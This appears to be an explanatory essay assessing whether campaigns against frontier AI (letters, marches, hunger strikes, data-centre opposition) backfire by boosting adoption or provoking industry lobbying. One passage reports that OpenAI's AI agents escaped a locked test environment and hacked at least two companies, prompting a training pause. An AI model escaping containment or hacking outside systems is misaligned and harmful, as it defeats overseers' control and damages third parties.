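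Campaigners disagree about whether to take the risk. Ngo counts trying to make the American government take AGI much more seriously as one of the alignment community's current mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* replies that the government may be one of the few ways to restrain companies, such as xAI, that do not limit themselves. A reader on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* agreed that public advocacy has risks, but thought that Ngo's framing exaggerated them and that the same kind of argument would work equally well in the opposite direction.

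The risk probably depends on whether the warning describes the technology as dangerous only in a rival's hands or in anyone's. A government told that AGI would be disastrous in China's hands has a reason to build it first. It has much less reason to race if it is told that nobody, including its own engineers, could control AGI. Scientists gave the superpowers this second kind of warning in the 1980s, when they calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet and ruin harvests even in the country that attacked first. Mikhail Gorbachev said that this research had encouraged him to act against nuclear weapons. Like Altman, he was describing his own motives years afterwards, and the Soviet Union also had strong economic reasons to want fewer missiles.

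## Campaigns against frontier AI and the use of AI

Most campaigns against frontier AI ask companies to stop building more powerful systems but don't ask the public to stop using existing ones. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and the first big one of this kind, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market. ChatGPT's growth since then therefore doesn't mean that the letter failed, and it would count as a backfire only if the letter caused some of that growth.

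Adoption in this section means either using AI tools or building them, including the data centres they run on.

### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

| Date | Action | Size | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on a pause | 31,810 signatures | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
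| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Three people | An end to the race to build more powerful AI |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | At least 71,390 signatures | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| February 2026 | March in London | About 300 people | Public support for a pause from the heads of AI companies |
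| March 2026 | March in San Francisco | Up to 200 people | A pause by each leading company if the others pause too |
| July 2026 | Letter from AI company employees | 1,324 signatures by 2 August | Government help in developing ways to slow AI down |
| October 2026 | Walkout in 50 American cities and campuses | No national count | A freeze on development, and new laws |
| November 2026 | March in London | About 1,000 people | An international treaty to pause the most advanced systems |
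| December 2026 | March in London | Hundreds of people | Government controls on AI and data centres |

No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction two months later, but it did not commit them to any specific action.

The protest group PauseAI started in the Netherlands that May. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Stop AI, a group founded in California in 2024, wants a ban on developing AGI and uses more disruptive methods. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

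On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that the company stop developing AI and work to halt the global race to build it. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind a few days later. Trazzi soon fainted and, on the advice of two doctors, ended his strike. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that Anthropic had not publicly responded after two weeks.

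The superintelligence statement had a much wider range of supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Future of Life Institute's page for the *Statement on Superintelligence* has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition, while another page on the institute's website gives 134,015. The institute may have updated the two pages at different times.

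Crowd sizes are even less certain. Lloyd Evans, writing in The Spectator, counted about 100 activists at the start of the February march in London. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, said more than 300 people marched. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives 300 at the peak and quotes another organiser's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". Late arrivals could explain the gap between 100 and 300, but not a report of thousands.

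Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people joined the San Francisco march in March, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the number between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The October walkout took place across 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office.

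Even with rough counts, the London protests have clearly grown, though the crowds are still small for the city. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people, and the one on 21 November 2026 attracted about 1,000, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull the Plug, led hundreds more to Downing Street (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

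The July 2026 letter came from inside the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it five days later. The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for a pause.

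Three years of protests may have made the idea of slowing down more familiar to these employees, but a more immediate cause was an incident at OpenAI. A week before the letter, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The security failure brought about the kind of temporary halt that campaigners had wanted since 2023.

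Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The mad cow disease scare similarly helped the campaign against GM crops.

### Rising use and rising concern

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them dislike where it is going. Transformer reports that in a recent NBC News poll, AI had a lower net favorability rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

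Surveys by the Pew Research Center show how both trends developed among American adults.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used ChatGPT | Not yet released | 18% | 34% |
| Feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI | 37% | 52% | 50% |

Both rows are higher in 2025 than in 2021, which could suggest that warnings act as advertising, but they rose at different times. Concern was still at 38% in December 2022, jumped to 52% by the following August, and then stopped rising while the share of people who had used ChatGPT nearly doubled. The jump came in the months when millions of people first tried ChatGPT, the pause letter appeared, and the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement. These surveys can't show how much each of these contributed.

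AI use can grow for reasons unrelated to campaigns. AI tools have become much better and cheaper, and software companies have built them into programs that people already had. Employers also require staff to use them. An insurance clerk who has to use an AI system at work may start to worry about losing the job because of it. The clerk then appears in the two surveys as both a new user and a newly worried person.

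Measuring the campaigns' effect on adoption requires an estimate of how many people would have used AI without them. Pew found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025. If 40% would have used it without any campaign, the campaigns cut adoption by 15%, even though use nearly doubled. If only 30% would have, the campaigns raised adoption by 13%.

Protest and adoption also have a common cause. A more capable system is more useful to customers and can do more damage, so it attracts both users and protesters.

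The adoption formula gives a better idea of how likely a backfire is. In 2025 Pew found that 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI. A campaign could therefore raise awareness by at most about 5%, and it would reduce use if it cut willingness to use AI by more than that. Awareness of ChatGPT is similarly high, which is one reason the QuitGPT boycott did not bring it a rush of new users.

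Publicity from protests can help less familiar products more. A newspaper reader in September 2025 might have learned from the hunger strikes that Anthropic existed, and gone on to try Claude. The strikes involved only three people at two sites, so they probably didn't produce many customers this way, but a national campaign against one new AI product could. Campaigners who want to avoid this can direct their protests at the industry or the most famous company, though an industry is harder to shame than a single firm.

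### Experiments on warnings about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the largest of these studies in 2025. They tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from problems such as biased decisions and disinformation. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

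This is good evidence that warnings about AI can move opinion in the direction campaigners intend, because the researchers planned their analysis in advance and had large comparison groups. But the participants only read some headlines in an online survey, and people who worry more about AI may not use it less.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after, though this was not really an experiment. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded, rose from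 50.5% to 56.9%.

The change was greatest among people who said they had known little about the subject. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided they had known less than they thought.

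The study had no comparison group. Some people might have given a higher number the second time because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt others in the room expected it. A fairer test would have invited more people than the hall could hold, admitted some of them at random and surveyed everyone. It would also help if the speaker were not one of the researchers. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

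Warnings about extinction may work less well on people who did not choose to hear them. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes a large British study that tested messages meant to alarm people about AI. The extinction message largely failed, while messages about warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children did better. Ng is a fierce critic of these campaigns, but his account is consistent with a 2025 poll, reported by Transformer, in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. These findings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can increase a worry that still ranks below the others.

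In an experiment with 1,794 people in three countries, short stories about one victim of an AI system increased concern more than stories that gave statistics.

None of these studies measured whether people used AI more or less afterwards. This could be important for messages about jobs, because a warning could raise both concern and adoption in the same person. For example, an accountant who hears that AI will replace accountants may become more worried about AI and also sign up for a course in it.

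Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about how AI works were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. If that is right, a campaign that makes AI sound mysterious and almost supernatural could add to its appeal, while one that explains how a chatbot makes mistakes could reduce it. This is only an inference, because the study did not test warnings. Researchers could test it by showing people different warnings at random and then, with their permission, recording how often they opened AI apps over the next three months.

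### Disruptive protest

A blockade or a hunger strike gets more coverage than a leaflet, but it may put people off the protesters. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran experiments in which people learned about different kinds of protest. Actions such as blocking roads and damaging property reduced support for the movement. People thought the behaviour was immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters.

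Other groups in the same movement may benefit. In two experiments on climate and animal-rights campaigns, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that radical tactics by one group increased support for a more moderate one. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar result when they surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise is small, and a United Nations climate summit was also in the news that week, but there was no sign that the blockade reduced support for the more moderate group.

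If AI protests work in the same way, Stop AI's blockades could make the group less popular and PauseAI more respectable. Violence is a greater risk. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack at once. Transformer reports that many social media users cheered it, but people who post jokes about an attack are a poor sample of the public.

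All this research concerns support for a cause, not adoption of a technology. Someone delayed by a march may come to despise the marchers without having any reason to use ChatGPT more. Counter-buying would be the obvious way for anger at protesters to increase use, but so far nobody has documented it after an AI protest.

### Data centres

Local opposition to data centres can affect AI companies more directly than a march, because companies need land, power and permits to build. Residents usually object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and many have no view on frontier AI. National campaigns have also taken up the issue. According to Transformer, campaigners held several demonstrations against British data centres on the weekend of the February march.

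Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that between May 2024 and March 2025, American data center projects worth $18 billion were stopped and others worth $46 billion were delayed after local opposition. It put the combined total for the following three months at $98 billion. It found disputed projects in news reports and public records and added up their announced costs.

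Such totals can mislead. If a council postpones its vote on a $10 billion project by six months, the total includes the whole $10 billion, although the developer may lose only a small part of it. Developers also announce large round sums that they may never spend. A project that ran into opposition could also have failed because it had no customers or could not get enough electricity.

The climate news site Heatmap counted projects instead of dollars. It found that developers cancelled at least 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used 4.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. This count is stricter because it leaves out delays. But developers often apply in several places for a data centre they intend to build only once. If a company applies in three counties and drops two, that counts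 as two cancelled projects, even though the company can still build the data centre it planned.

Some developers respond to local opposition by changing a data centre's design or looking for another site nearby. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to bring the site of a huge data centre called Project Blue inside the city limits, where it could have used city water. The developer continued the project outside the city with a design that needed less water. That October, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another one in the region.

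Investors have noticed the opposition but have not stopped investing. In 2026 the bank Jefferies told clients that cancelled projects and growing resistance were "sapping confidence", according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Morgan Stanley's strategists heard about job losses and electricity bills in meetings with investors. SpaceX, which has a large AI business, warned in its prospectus that public hostility could lead to restrictions on AI. That warning means little on its own, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Axios concluded that investors were still putting large amounts of money into AI.

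Local opposition may limit AI or only move data centres elsewhere, depending on how scarce good sites are. A data centre in Ohio can run a chatbot for someone in Tucson, so users don't need one in their own town. Suppose a company needs 1,000 megawatts by January and loses a 200-megawatt site. If it has a spare site ready, its users will notice nothing. If a replacement takes another year, the company will have 20% less computing power than it needs until the replacement opens, and may have to raise prices, limit use or postpone training a new model. Opposition causes a lasting shortage only if so many places reject data centres that companies can't replace sites as fast as they lose them.

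A delay before construction costs a developer less in interest than the delays that ruined some nuclear plants, because the developer has not yet borrowed most of the money. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company that has already ordered them loses a lot of money if the building is late. Rivals may also get ahead in the meantime.

Refusals can also send data centres to poorer districts with fewer lawyers, or to other countries. We can't tell how often this happens from the number of blocked projects. Researchers would have to check whether each developer that lost a site opened the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later, and compare the total capacity opened each year with what companies had planned.

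### Money against regulation

Campaigns can also provoke their opponents into organising. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It has reported raising more than $75 million for American elections and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. If its spending leaves the industry with weaker rules than it would have faced without any campaign against AI, the campaign has backfired, even if it brought ChatGPT no new customers.

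The AI industry's election spending is hard to attribute to the protests. Leading the Future appeared in 2025, when AI protests in London still attracted a few dozen people, and its founders were worried about AI laws that differed from state to state. Warnings about AI had helped to inspire some of those laws, but an industry with this much money at stake would probably have spent money on elections anyway, as oil and drug companies do.

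In response to this spending, two former congressmen, one from each party, set up Public First Action to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. In California, after the campaign group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, OpenAI proposed a competing one. OpenAI later pledged $10 million to a coalition for child-safety rules. Companies that fund campaigns for regulation can help decide what the regulation says.

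Some states passed laws on frontier AI safety despite Leading the Future's spending. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers said they were behind the country's three strongest such state laws and urged the laboratories to agree on a common pace of development.

Congress could still override such laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would cancel state laws limiting AI development, while leaving states in charge of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI. Ng supports it, and complains that campaigners turned to the states after failing in Washington. He argues that one badly written state law could hold back AI across the country. If Congress passed the proposal because of the state laws, and put nothing in their place, campaigners' success in the states would have led to a ban on the kind of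 laws they had won there. They could still fight data centres through local planning rules.
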